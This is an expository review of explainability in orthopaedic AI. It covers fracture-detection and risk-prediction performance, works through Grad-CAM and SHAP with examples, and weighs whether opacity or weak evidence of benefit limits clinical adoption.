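# Explainability and the clinical adoption of AI in orthopaedics and related surgical specialties

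## What AI does in orthopaedics and what it means to explain a model

Orthopaedics is the branch of surgery that treats bones, joints, ligaments and tendons. Orthopaedic surgeons work from images, keep large registries of operations and outcomes, and plan many procedures using measurements, so the specialty is an obvious place to apply artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have built models that detect fractures on X-rays, estimate a patient's risk of complications, and propose the size and position of an implant. Most of these models give an answer without showing how they produced it. The same problem arises in neurosurgery and spine surgery, which use similar images and planning software.

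Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a model gave a particular output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in orthopedic surgery* (Oettl, Oeding and Samuelsson, 2024) defines it similarly for surgeons, and uses the common term "black box" for a model that returns a result without explanation. Such a model is also called opaque. It may be too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, or its maker may keep its workings secret.

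Few medical AI models reach patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 6% of AI studies in the United Kingdom's National Health Service lead to routine use. People in the field disagree about the cause. Many orthopaedic authors blame opacity, arguing that surgeons will not act on advice that nobody can check. Others blame weak evidence that the tools help patients, or software that does not fit into clinicians' working day. *Artificial intelligence in orthopedics* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists opacity, poor fit with workflow and reduced accuracy in new hospitals, without ranking them. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know what the tools do and what an explanation of one consists of.

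### Three clinical tasks

Reading images is the most developed use, and fracture detection is its leading example. Sukhbaatar, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, pooled 11 studies of commercial fracture software. Sensitivity, the share of real fractures that the software flags, was 92.0%. Specificity, the share of fracture-free X-rays that it correctly leaves unflagged, was 92.1%. If an emergency department took 1,000 X-rays and 200 showed a fracture, software with those scores would flag 184 fractures, miss 16 and raise 63 false alarms. Results varied considerably, even for the same product. Rayvolve had a specificity of 91% in one of the studies and 70% in another. Sensitivity also varied by body part in *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection*, which covered 3,013 children and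 three commercial products. It was 88% to 95% on forearms and lower legs but as low as 73% on elbows. In January 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, conditionally recommended several fracture tools to help clinicians in urgent care while hospitals gather more evidence.

The other common imaging task is grading osteoarthritis of the knee, in which the joint's cartilage wears away. Clinicians use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and accounts for narrowing of the joint space, bony spurs and hardening of the bone under the cartilage. They often disagree on the grade. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* cites agreement between readers of 0.56 to 0.80 across studies, where 1 would be perfect. Models learn from these same human grades,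 which limits how accurate a model can be shown to be. In *Knee Osteoarthritis Severity Grading Using Contrastive Learning Image Pre-Training* (2026), a model gave the reference grade for 76.9% of 1,650 X-rays from a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

Risk prediction models use tabular data, such as age, weight, blood results, existing illnesses and type of operation, instead of images. They output a probability, for example a 7% chance of a complication within 30 days. The usual measure of their performance is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the complication than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0.

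How accurately a model predicts depends on the outcome. Kim and colleagues describe a model for predicting blood transfusion after joint replacement that scored 0.842 on the developers' own data and 0.880 in external validation, meaning a test on patients from places or periods not used to build the model. Complications in general are harder to predict. Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, used the records of 517,826 American hip and knee replacements, of which 6.67% led to a complication within 30 days, and reached an AUC of only 0.678. For blood clots, published scores vary widely. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Predicting Venous Thromboembolism After Joint Arthroplasty*, found 34 models with AUCs from 0.579 to 0.982 and judged all of them at high risk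 of bias. Only two of the nine studies behind those models included external validation, and their AUCs were near the bottom of the range, between 0.61 and 0.65.

Of the tasks AI does in orthopaedics, planning is the most directly tied to the operation. Before a knee replacement, the surgeon must predict which size of implant will fit, traditionally by laying templates over an X-ray. *3D imaging‐based AI models outperform demographic models and excel in tibial sizing* (Elsheikh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that predict the size. Models that used X-rays or scans predicted the exact size in roughly 80% to 87% of cases and came within one size in more than 94%. Models that used only facts such as age, sex, height and weight predicted the exact size about half the time. Only one of the 13 studies included external validation.

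For hip replacement, the software produces a fuller plan. The system in *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (2026) uses a CT scan to plan the size and angles of the artificial socket, the target leg length, and the size and alignment of the stem that goes into the thighbone. A senior surgeon confirms the plan and may depart from it during the operation. *Enhancing gait therapy with artificial intelligence*, a 2026 editorial, summarises a review by Wang and colleagues in which this kind of planning kept the average error in socket angle under 3 degrees and at least halved planning time. Wang and colleagues also noted a lack of good randomised studies.

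### Why a deep network is opaque

Nearly all the imaging tools and much of the planning software use deep neural networks. Such a network takes in an image as a grid of brightness values. Its first layer computes weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of pixels to produce new grids, called feature maps, which have high values wherever a simple pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's maps, and after dozens of layers the last one produces a score for "fracture". The network commonly has millions of weights, which training sets by repeatedly making small corrections to reduce the error on labelled examples. Engineers don't choose these weights, and nobody records what a given feature map represents.

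Anyone who has the model can inspect all of these numbers, but a surgeon would learn nothing from them because they do not correspond to anything a surgeon has a word for. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) attribute this problem to the fact that deep networks do not break down into parts that make intuitive sense, and they note that some networks already had more than 200 layers.

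Risk models can be opaque too. Kim and colleagues contrast deep learning with older machine-learning methods, which they call inherently interpretable, and they include random forests among these older methods. That seems generous, because a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree alone is a readable chain of yes-or-no questions, but Joachim and colleagues considered forests of 100 to 300 trees, each 5 to 15 levels deep, and no clinician can hold that in mind. Some models are readable by design, simple enough that their own workings serve as the explanation. The main example in medicine is additive models, which sum a separate score for each risk factor. Other models need a separate method to explain an output after the fact, which is called post hoc explanation.

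### Explanation, documentation and uncertainty

Suppose a fracture tool returns "distal radius fracture, 0.87" for a wrist X-ray. A clinician might want to know what in the image produced the 0.87, and only an answer to that question counts as an explanation of the output.

Documentation covers how the developers built and tested the system, whose X-rays they used for training, how it performed on children or on older scanners, what it is for and where it is known to fail. It is the same for every patient. Longo and colleagues propose a "Transparency Statement" that tells patients the role of the AI in their care, its tested performance and its known failures. Even thorough documentation does not make an opaque model less opaque. Regulations and journals use "transparency" to mean both documenting a system and making the model itself understandable, which causes a good deal of confusion.

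An uncertainty estimate indicates how far the 0.87 can be trusted, but doesn't explain why the model produced it. The score measures how strongly the model favours "fracture", and a network can give a high score to an image unlike anything in its training data. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe two common ways to estimate uncertainty. Engineers can train several networks separately and compare their answers, or run one network many times with random parts of it switched off. If five networks return scores between 0.85 and 0.89, the result is at least stable, but if the scores range from 0.40 to 0.95, a person should look at the film again.

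Calibration is related to uncertainty but is assessed across groups of patients. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs. In an example from Kim and colleagues, about one in five patients given a 20% risk of transfusion should need one. A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated, since doubling every predicted risk below 50% would not change the ranking of those patients. Some products combine several of these outputs on one screen. Kim and colleagues reproduce a display from SafeTKA, a knee replacement application made by Connecteve, a company listed among the review's affiliations. The display shows a calibrated probability, an indicator of uncertainty and a ranked list of the factors behind the estimate, and only the list is an explanation.

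Trust and reliance are different, but studies that measure one often draw conclusions about the other. Trust is what a clinician says or feels about a tool, and reliance is whether the clinician acts on its output. Questionnaires measure trust. To measure reliance, researchers usually run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same images with and without the tool, and count how often the tool's advice changes an answer. A surgeon may give a tool two out of five on a trust questionnaire and still change a diagnosis when the tool puts a red box on the film. When people accept a machine's advice even though it is wrong, psychologists call this automation bias. It is a failure of reliance and may occur however much people say they trust the machine.

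The other two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, apply to explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a clinician. Aktas and colleagues point out that an explanation can have either one without the other. For example, some networks for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays relied on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would look absurd to a clinician but be faithful, so it would expose the fault. If the heatmap instead highlighted the edge of the lung while the network was using the drain, it would look convincing but be unfaithful. A clinician could not tell this second heatmap from a faithful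 one, so matching clinical expectations does not show that an explanation is faithful. Only experiments on the models can show whether the common explanation methods are faithful.

### Heatmaps and Grad-CAM

In imaging, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heatmap, which is a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Many commercial fracture tools instead draw a rectangle around the suspected fracture. In most designs this rectangle is part of the output itself, because the network's task was to detect and locate fractures. It shows the clinician where to look but doesn't explain the finding, although it is easily mistaken for a saliency map.

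Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, is the most common way to make a heatmap. It works on the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last one that still preserves the layout of the image. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $A^k_{ij}$ for the number in its cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's score for class $c$, here "fracture". The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the fracture score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of the map:

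$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is one weight per feature map, large if the pattern in that map tends to push the score towards "fracture" and negative if it pushes the other way. Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero (the operation called ReLU):

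$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

An invented network has two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell over the end of the radius, the maps hold 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and the cell appears bright. In a cell over the thumb, they hold 1 and 6, so the total is −0.7 and the cell stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to zero because they want to show only the regions that count in favour of the class, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. However, a clinician can't see what counted against a fracture, because a dark area may have had no influence on the score or may have lowered it sharply.

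The grid is also very coarse. A heatmap has only as many cells as each of the feature maps it comes from. In the widely used ResNet family of networks, the last feature maps are 7 by 7 for an input image 224 pixels wide, so each cell is 32 pixels across. If the X-ray shows 21 centimetres of forearm and wrist, one cell covers 3 centimetres, while a hairline fracture may be less than a millimetre wide. The older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe had a 14 by 14 grid, which reduces the cell width to 1.5 centimetres, still far wider than such a fracture. Software normally stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and smooths the transitions, so the surgeon sees a soft glow with no visible squares, which makes the heatmap look much more precise than its 49 values allow.

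Even a perfectly faithful map of this kind shows only which area influenced the model's output, not why. If the cell over the wrist is highlighted, the cause may be a break in the bone's outer surface, swelling in the soft tissue or the edge of a plaster cast, all of which fit within 3 centimetres. The map is even harder to use when the answer is "no fracture", because no particular spot should then be highlighted.

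Newer networks called vision transformers divide the image into patches and compute, at each layer, how much weight each patch gives to every other. Longo and colleagues regard the resulting attention maps as a form of built-in interpretability, comparable to Grad-CAM. The maps look similar, but attention weights describe how information moves between patches inside the network, and a patch can receive a lot of attention without changing the final score.

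Another approach is to change the image and see how the output changes. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides an X-ray into irregular regions, blanks out different combinations of them, runs the network on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The regions with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Since LIME and Grad-CAM measure different things, they sometimes highlight different parts of the same X-ray. Aktas and colleagues warn against resolving such a conflict by choosing the map that agrees with one's own reading, which would defeat the purpose of checking.

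### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the standard tool for explaining risk models. SHAP builds on game theory from the 1950s, when Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute jointly. SHAP similarly divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and a baseline among the patient's characteristics, which modellers call features.

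Suppose a model predicts a complication risk of 4% for a patient with neither diabetes nor anaemia, 7% with diabetes only, 6% with anaemia only and 13% with both. For a patient with both conditions, Shapley values divide the increase of 9 percentage points over the 4% baseline between the two. If diabetes is added first, it raises the risk from 4% to 7%, or 3 points. If it is added after anaemia, it raises the risk from 6% to 13%, or 7 points. The Shapley value for diabetes is the average of these two increases, 5 points.

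| Order in which the factors enter | Points for diabetes | Points for anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, then anaemia | 3 | 6 |
| Anaemia, then diabetes | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

The shares add up to the full 9 points. Alone, the two conditions would add 3 and 2 points, so the other 4 arise only from the combination. The method splits those 4 equally because of a convention about fairness among players, not because anything in the patient's physiology requires it.

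With more features there are more orders to average over, and the general formula for the share $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the prediction when the model has only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$; with two features it is always one half, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only this one meets all three of these conditions: the shares sum to the prediction, an absent feature has a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls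 when a change to the model makes that feature matter more.

The proof does not specify what "absent" means, and the attributions depend on the definition. A risk model cannot run if the value for diabetes is missing, so SHAP substitutes an average over other patients. Its usual baseline is therefore the model's average prediction instead of the prediction for a healthy patient. Suppose that in the example 20% of patients have diabetes and 10% have anaemia, independently of each other. The baseline becomes 4.88%, and the same patient with the same 13% risk now gets about 4.2 points for diabetes and 4.0 for anaemia. Both sets of figures are valid, but they compare the patient with different people. If a display omits the baseline, the surgeon cannot tell which comparison it shows.

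The 20 features in the model of Joachim and colleagues form more than a million groups, so software commonly approximates the calculation. Several of the approximations that Lundberg and Lee describe treat features as independent, which they seldom are in surgical patients. Filling in values independently may produce a patient with congestive heart failure whom the anaesthetist has graded as completely healthy. The explanation then depends partly on how the model responds to combinations of values that real patients do not have.

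In that hip and knee model, the anaesthetist's grade of overall fitness for surgery had the largest SHAP values, followed by the preoperative red-cell level, age and the length of the operation. These values describe the model and do not show that shortening an operation would prevent complications, since difficult cases take longer. The surgeon also cannot know the length of an operation beforehand. SHAP divides each prediction exactly among the features, but this does not make the prediction more accurate, and with an AUC of 0.678 the model's estimates are rough. Joachim and colleagues reported individual contributions in log-odds, a logarithmic scale on which the contributions add up properly but do not translate into fixed numbers of percentage points.

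They focus on writing guidelines and argue that SHAP is unsuited to it, because SHAP explains predictions one patient at a time, whereas a hospital protocol needs a rule for everybody. They prefer partial dependence plots, which set one feature to the same value for all patients, repeat this for a series of values, and show how the average prediction changes. In these plots, predicted risk was higher when the red-cell level (haematocrit) fell below 38% or the operation lasted more than two hours. The two methods agreed almost entirely on whether a feature raised or lowered risk, so the choice between them depends on whether the question is about one patient or a population.

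### Examples, concepts and written reasons

Example-based explanations point to cases instead of assigning numbers. The simplest form retrieves past X-rays that the network represents in a similar way, along with their diagnoses. Some networks have the comparison built in and classify a new image by its similarity to stored prototypes. These explanations are useful only if the stored cases are relevant, and a library of adult wrists will be little help with a child's. Another form is the counterfactual, a change to the input that would alter the output. For the invented patient with diabetes and anaemia, the model's prediction without the anaemia would be 7% instead of 13%, a drop of 6 points, although SHAP attributed only 4 points to anaemia. A surgeon considering treating the anaemia before operating would find the 6-point figure more relevant, provided the model has captured cause and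 effect, which a model trained on past records may well not have done.

Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour in terms clinicians use, such as a break in the bone's outer surface or a bony spur. The best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), needs a set of images that show the concept and a set that do not. An analyst runs both sets through the network, finds the direction in its internal numbers that best separates them, and measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for the diagnosis. A result of 90% for "break in the outer surface" would mean that the fracture score is sensitive to that sign in nine cases out of ten. Because the analyst chooses the concepts, TCAV cannot reveal a sign or shortcut that nobody thought to test. Developers can also build concepts into the model from the start. Kim and colleagues show a system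 for knee osteoarthritis that first grades bony spurs and joint-space narrowing, then derives the Kellgren–Lawrence grade from those scores by explicit rules. A surgeon who doubts the grade can check each score against the film, although a network still produces the scores from the pixels.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give their reasons in writing. A model that handles both images and text may report a fracture on an X-ray and add that the outer surface of the bone is interrupted and the fragment is tilted backwards. This is the most natural form of explanation for a clinician and the hardest to assess. The model generates the explanation in the same way as the diagnosis, word by word from patterns in its training data, so the stated reasons may have played no part in the answer. Aktas and colleagues warn that such text may be a rationalisation after the fact,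 and they would judge it separately for clinical usefulness, factual accuracy, grounding in the image and faithfulness to the model's own process. Some systems attach references by retrieving passages from a library of orthopaedic texts, which Longo and colleagues recommend to reduce invented content. The surgeon can use a reference to check whether a statement about fractures is true, but not whether the model found this fracture for the reason it gave.

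## The view that surgeons cannot rely on what they cannot check

Many orthopaedic authors believe that opacity keeps working models out of the clinic. In *Explainable AI in Orthopedics*, Amirian, Carlson and colleagues (2023) wrote that a lack of explainability hinders the adoption of AI in healthcare, particularly in orthopaedics. Later that year, Zsidai, Hilkert and colleagues called explainability a key feature for detecting errors, eliminating bias and building trust, in the first part of a research guide that Longo and colleagues continued in 2026. In 2024, Oettl and colleagues raised three concerns about opacity: clinicians used to justifying decisions may resist advice that comes without reasons, biases in the training data are hard to find, and developers struggle to trace the cause of a wrong prediction.

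Surgeons in other fields hold the same view. *Can surgeons trust AI?* (Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2025) calls explainability inevitable if AI is to become part of surgical care. *Unveiling the Algorithm* (Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) calls it "a prerequisite for responsible innovation". Four arguments support this view, and each depends on different facts.

### Checking the output against the patient

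A surgeon rarely decides from an image or a score alone, but also examines the patient and hears how the injury happened. Much of this information never reaches the model. When the model's output and the examination disagree, the surgeon needs to know what the output is based on to decide how much weight to give each. A surgeon who gets only the output therefore cannot properly combine it with the other information. Amirian and colleagues make this argument, writing that explanations let clinicians verify a recommendation against their own knowledge and experience. Rosen, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence algorithms in orthopaedics*, apply it to fracture detection and outcome prediction.

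Surgeons may not know how to adjust a risk score if they cannot check what it reflects. Suppose a model gives a 10% risk of complications for a patient with heart failure. A surgeon who raises that estimate because of the heart failure counts it twice if the model already took it into account, but should raise it if the model had no such information. A list of the model's inputs would show whether it had this information, but only an explanation of this prediction would show how much the heart failure raised the estimate. Sharma, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Postoperative Complications in Orthopedics*, add that one hospital's routines can create spurious correlations in its data, which the model learns along with the real risks.

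Brandenburg and colleagues argue that surgeons must be able to rely on an AI system with confidence because they often have little time to question its recommendations. In their view, such confidence requires surgeons to understand why the system produced an output and how uncertain that output is, but it doesn't require perfectly accurate predictions.

### A hip fracture that only the model reports

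An elderly woman falls and has pain in her groin, but she can put weight on the leg. Her X-ray looks normal to the surgeon. The software returns "hip fracture, 0.81". The software may be right, because some hip fractures do not show on X-rays, and a patient can sometimes walk on a fracture whose ends have jammed together. If the surgeon misses a fracture, the bone may slip and she may need a larger operation.

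With only the number, the surgeon can look at the film again, take another view, ask a radiologist, order a CT or MRI scan, or send the patient home with advice to return if the pain gets worse. The surgeon can also estimate how far the alarm should change the diagnosis. Suppose the chance of a fracture seemed to be 5% before the software ran. With the sensitivity of 92.0% and specificity of 92.1% that Sukhbaatar and colleagues found for commercial products, the software flags a film with a fracture about 11.6 times as often as one without. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives

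$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.920}{0.079}\approx 0.61$$

which corresponds to a probability of 38%. However, those accuracy figures cover all kinds of fractures, including many that any surgeon would see. The software probably finds fewer of the fractures that surgeons miss. If it found only 40% of them, with the same rate of false alarms, the probability would be 21%. The surgeon doesn't know which figure is closer, but either is high enough to justify a scan, so the bare number already supports a sensible decision.

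A good explanation has to name the sign that the software detected, so that the surgeon can check it. If the software reported an interruption in the fine lines of bone that run through the neck of the femur, the surgeon could look there, compare it with the other hip and perhaps find a sign that was easy to miss. If the software reported a dark line across the neck, the surgeon might see that the line continued past the edge of the bone into the soft tissue. It would then probably be a fold of skin, and the surgeon could give the alarm much less weight. A heatmap could not distinguish these two cases.

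Even an explanation that shows the surgeon where to look fails if the fracture leaves no mark that a person can see, because the bone there looks normal. The view that surgeons cannot rely on what they cannot check therefore assumes that surgeons can verify the model's reasons and that the explanation accurately reflects them.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence in Orthopedic Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes the same problem as not knowing when to rely on a recommendation and when to override it. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 review of AI in neurosurgery, goes further, saying surgeons cannot judge this without understanding the model's reasoning, its failure modes and the limits of its competence. But testing can reveal failure modes and limits. A surgeon who knew how the software performs on hip films that look normal to surgeons would know whether 21% or 38% was closer, without understanding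 its reasoning.

### Answering for the operation

A joint replacement cannot be undone. On this view, anyone who does something irreversible to another person should be able to justify it, so a surgeon should be able to justify the operation. Saying that the software recommended it doesn't justify the operation, because that doesn't explain why the software recommended it. A surgeon should therefore not operate on the strength of advice whose reasons nobody can give.

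Surgeons seem to accept the premise about responsibility, though their acceptance doesn't establish what the law requires of them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) describes six focus groups that Duffourc and colleagues held with 18 surgeons, 11 from the European Union and seven from the United States. The participants agreed that surgeons remain responsible when they use AI, but were unsure about manufacturers' liability.

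Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, give a philosophical version of the argument. Patients trust physicians, who must now decide whether to trust a model. Physicians can answer for their trust in the model only if they have sufficient reason for it. An opaque model undermines that reason, and with it the patient's grounds for trusting the physician's advice. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the subject and quote a related worry that a physician whose diagnosis contradicts an opaque output may have no rational way to resolve the conflict.

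The argument requires more than the usual explanation methods provide. Mattioli and Pelillo accept that a list of influential features may be enough to tell someone about a risk, but they want a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism to justify an intervention. SHAP values describe only the model, so a surgeon who had all of them could still be unable to say why this patient should have this operation.

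The argument also assumes that a good record of accuracy cannot justify acting on a recommendation, which many people dispute. As an account of slow adoption, it further assumes that explanations would reduce surgeons' fear of blame. Lopes and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They write that however well the model is explained, a surgeon may override advice that later proves correct or follow advice that proves harmful. Uncertainty about who is then liable can discourage surgeons from using the tool at all.

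### What the patient agrees to

Informed consent requires the surgeon to tell the patient what an operation involves, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives, according to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). If a model influenced the surgeon's recommendation, the reasons for its output are part of the reasons for the recommendation. When nobody can state those reasons, the patient can accept or refuse the advice but cannot properly weigh it. Longo and colleagues conclude that opacity compromises the validity of consent.

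Lopes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an 18% risk of death within 30 days of surgery. SHAP might show that the main contributors are the patient's age, lung function and nutrition, and the complexity of the operation. The surgeon can explain this in plain language, and the patient might then ask about a simpler procedure or about eating better for some weeks before surgery. A patient told only the 18% figure would be less likely to ask about these options.

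The remedies these authors propose don't always fit their argument. Longo and colleagues want to give patients a "Transparency Statement", which is documentation. The SAGES white paper calls for surgeons to know the tool well enough to explain it and to be able to discuss care without it. A surgeon could meet both demands with a completely opaque model.

Blackman and Veerapen doubt that consent requires more. They compare an opaque diagnosis with an idiopathic disease, one whose cause is unknown, and point out that patients routinely consent to treatment for such diseases. The comparison is imperfect, because a doctor who cannot explain what caused a disease can usually still explain how they diagnosed it. But Blackman and Veerapen are right that a surgeon who uses the model alongside other evidence can explain that evidence to the patient. The argument from consent is strongest when the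 model's output is the main reason for the advice. It also assumes that patients want an explanation of the model's output, can understand a simplified version and would use it in deciding.

### Catching the wrong answer

The best-known case for explanation as a safeguard comes from research on pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

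The researchers also trained a system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission could have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have done well because they received more aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy.

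Similarly, if orthopaedic surgeons offered hip replacement only to the fittest patients with heart disease, a model might learn that heart disease protects against complications. Lopes and colleagues report a surgical case in which a SHAP analysis showed that a risk model systematically gave Black patients lower priority for elective operations. This was due to factors such as incomplete laboratory tests and delayed referral, not differences in physiology.

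These examples give developers good reason to examine a model before anyone uses it, but they are weaker evidence that an explanation will help a surgeon with one patient. In the pneumonia project, researchers found the error by reading the rules of a different model and never obtained an explanation from the neural networks. The SHAP analysis showed a pattern across a group of patients that a surgeon looking at one patient's score might not have noticed.

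For each patient, Brandenburg and colleagues suggest showing similar past cases and whether the model predicted them correctly. They also want the system to mark uncertain predictions, to support what they call the surgeon's "right to be skeptical". If the model had been wrong about six of the ten most similar patients, a surgeon would have good reason to doubt it based on its record, even without knowing its reasoning.

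Explanations can also lead surgeons to reject correct advice. Suppose a tool is right in 92 of 100 cases. If explanations help surgeons catch half of the eight errors, they prevent four mistakes, but if they also lead surgeons to reject 5% of the correct answers, they cause between four and five new ones. The argument from error detection holds only if wrong answers come with stranger reasons than right ones and surgeons can tell the difference. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to distinguish accurate from inaccurate predictions. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can create misplaced confidence, making surgeons less likely to catch the error.

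### Where the claim about adoption comes from

All four arguments concern what a careful surgeon should want. They do not show whether opacity keeps surgeons from using AI, which is a question about their behaviour. Papers that say it does often cite other papers that make the same claim.

Longo and colleagues write that surgeons' trust and consent both suffer when nobody can audit a model's decisions. Their only source for this is the 2024 article by Oettl and colleagues, which doesn't discuss consent and, on trust, states only that healthcare professionals "may exhibit resistance" to opaque recommendations. That article cites Caruana and colleagues for all three of its concerns, and their evidence on this point is the pneumonia project. The citations thus lead back to one research team that chose not to use an accurate model because it was opaque. Their decision shows that opacity can block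 a tool, but they made it about 30 years ago, outside surgery, while running a study. None of the three papers includes a survey of surgeons about why they do or don't use AI. The two orthopaedic papers also share two authors, Oettl and Samuelsson, so they are not independent.

Rosen and colleagues also support the claim with another review and with the 2023 guide by Zsidai and colleagues, while Amirian and colleagues state it without a source. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, a 2026 overview of existing reviews, lists limited explainability among the recurring barriers, alongside weak external validation, poor workflow integration and too little evidence on patient outcomes. Such an overview can show how often reviewers mention a barrier, but their agreement adds little evidence if they rely on the same few papers.

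Some supporters of this view also think other obstacles are larger. Longo and colleagues write that the barriers are "not primarily algorithmic" and blame engineering, organisation, regulation and culture. Lopes and colleagues, who call explainability a prerequisite, concede that the main obstacles are often structural. These positions are compatible if explainability is necessary for adoption but not sufficient. A hospital that cannot connect a tool to its records will not use it, however clear its explanations are, and connecting it achieves little if surgeons then ignore it. But if opacity is the main obstacle, surgeons who avoid these tools should cite it as a reason, and explainable tools should spread faster than equally accurate opaque ones.

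## The view that proof of performance matters more than explanation

Many philosophers and clinicians think a surgeon can have good grounds for relying on a model that nobody understands, provided there is evidence that it is accurate and that patients do better when clinicians use it. Blackman and Veerapen call this camp reliabilist. They found no consensus in the papers they reviewed on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and no trend towards one. They conclude that it need not be, provided a clinician weighs the output alongside other evidence, but they find the case for requiring explainability compelling when an opaque system makes decisions alone.

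### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors routinely use treatments that nobody can fully explain. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and researchers are still unsure how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better.

Theory has also misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, believing that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats should in theory have reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they increased them. Doctors discovered both errors only by counting outcomes.

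Reliabilists add that human judgement is opaque too. An experienced surgeon may suspect a fracture without being able to say why, and the reasons the surgeon gives afterwards may not be the ones that led to the diagnosis. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy on thousands of X-rays. If an opaque model finds 92 of every 100 fractures and an interpretable one finds 88, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model misses four more fractures per hundred and should be able to say what patients gain in return.

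Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can never outperform the best model overall. This is true, but it has little bearing on the choice a hospital faces. Developers with limited data rarely find the best possible model, and restricting the form of a model can stop it from learning chance patterns in its training data.

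Reliabilists and supporters of explanation interpret the pneumonia project differently. According to a rebuttal that Blackman and Veerapen quote, the model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death correctly predicted deaths under existing care, in which patients with asthma went straight to intensive care. The mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed intensive care. On this reading, hospitals should use a model only for the decision it was tested on.

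However, ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. Records from another hospital with the same admission policy would have shown the same low death rate among patients with asthma, so the model would have passed. Testing the admission decision itself would have meant sending some of those patients home. The researchers found the problem without that risk because they could read the rule.

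### Reliability as a reason for belief

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque model's output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Under this account, called computational reliabilism, a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose from a program that calculates doses reliably, even if nobody can follow the calculation.

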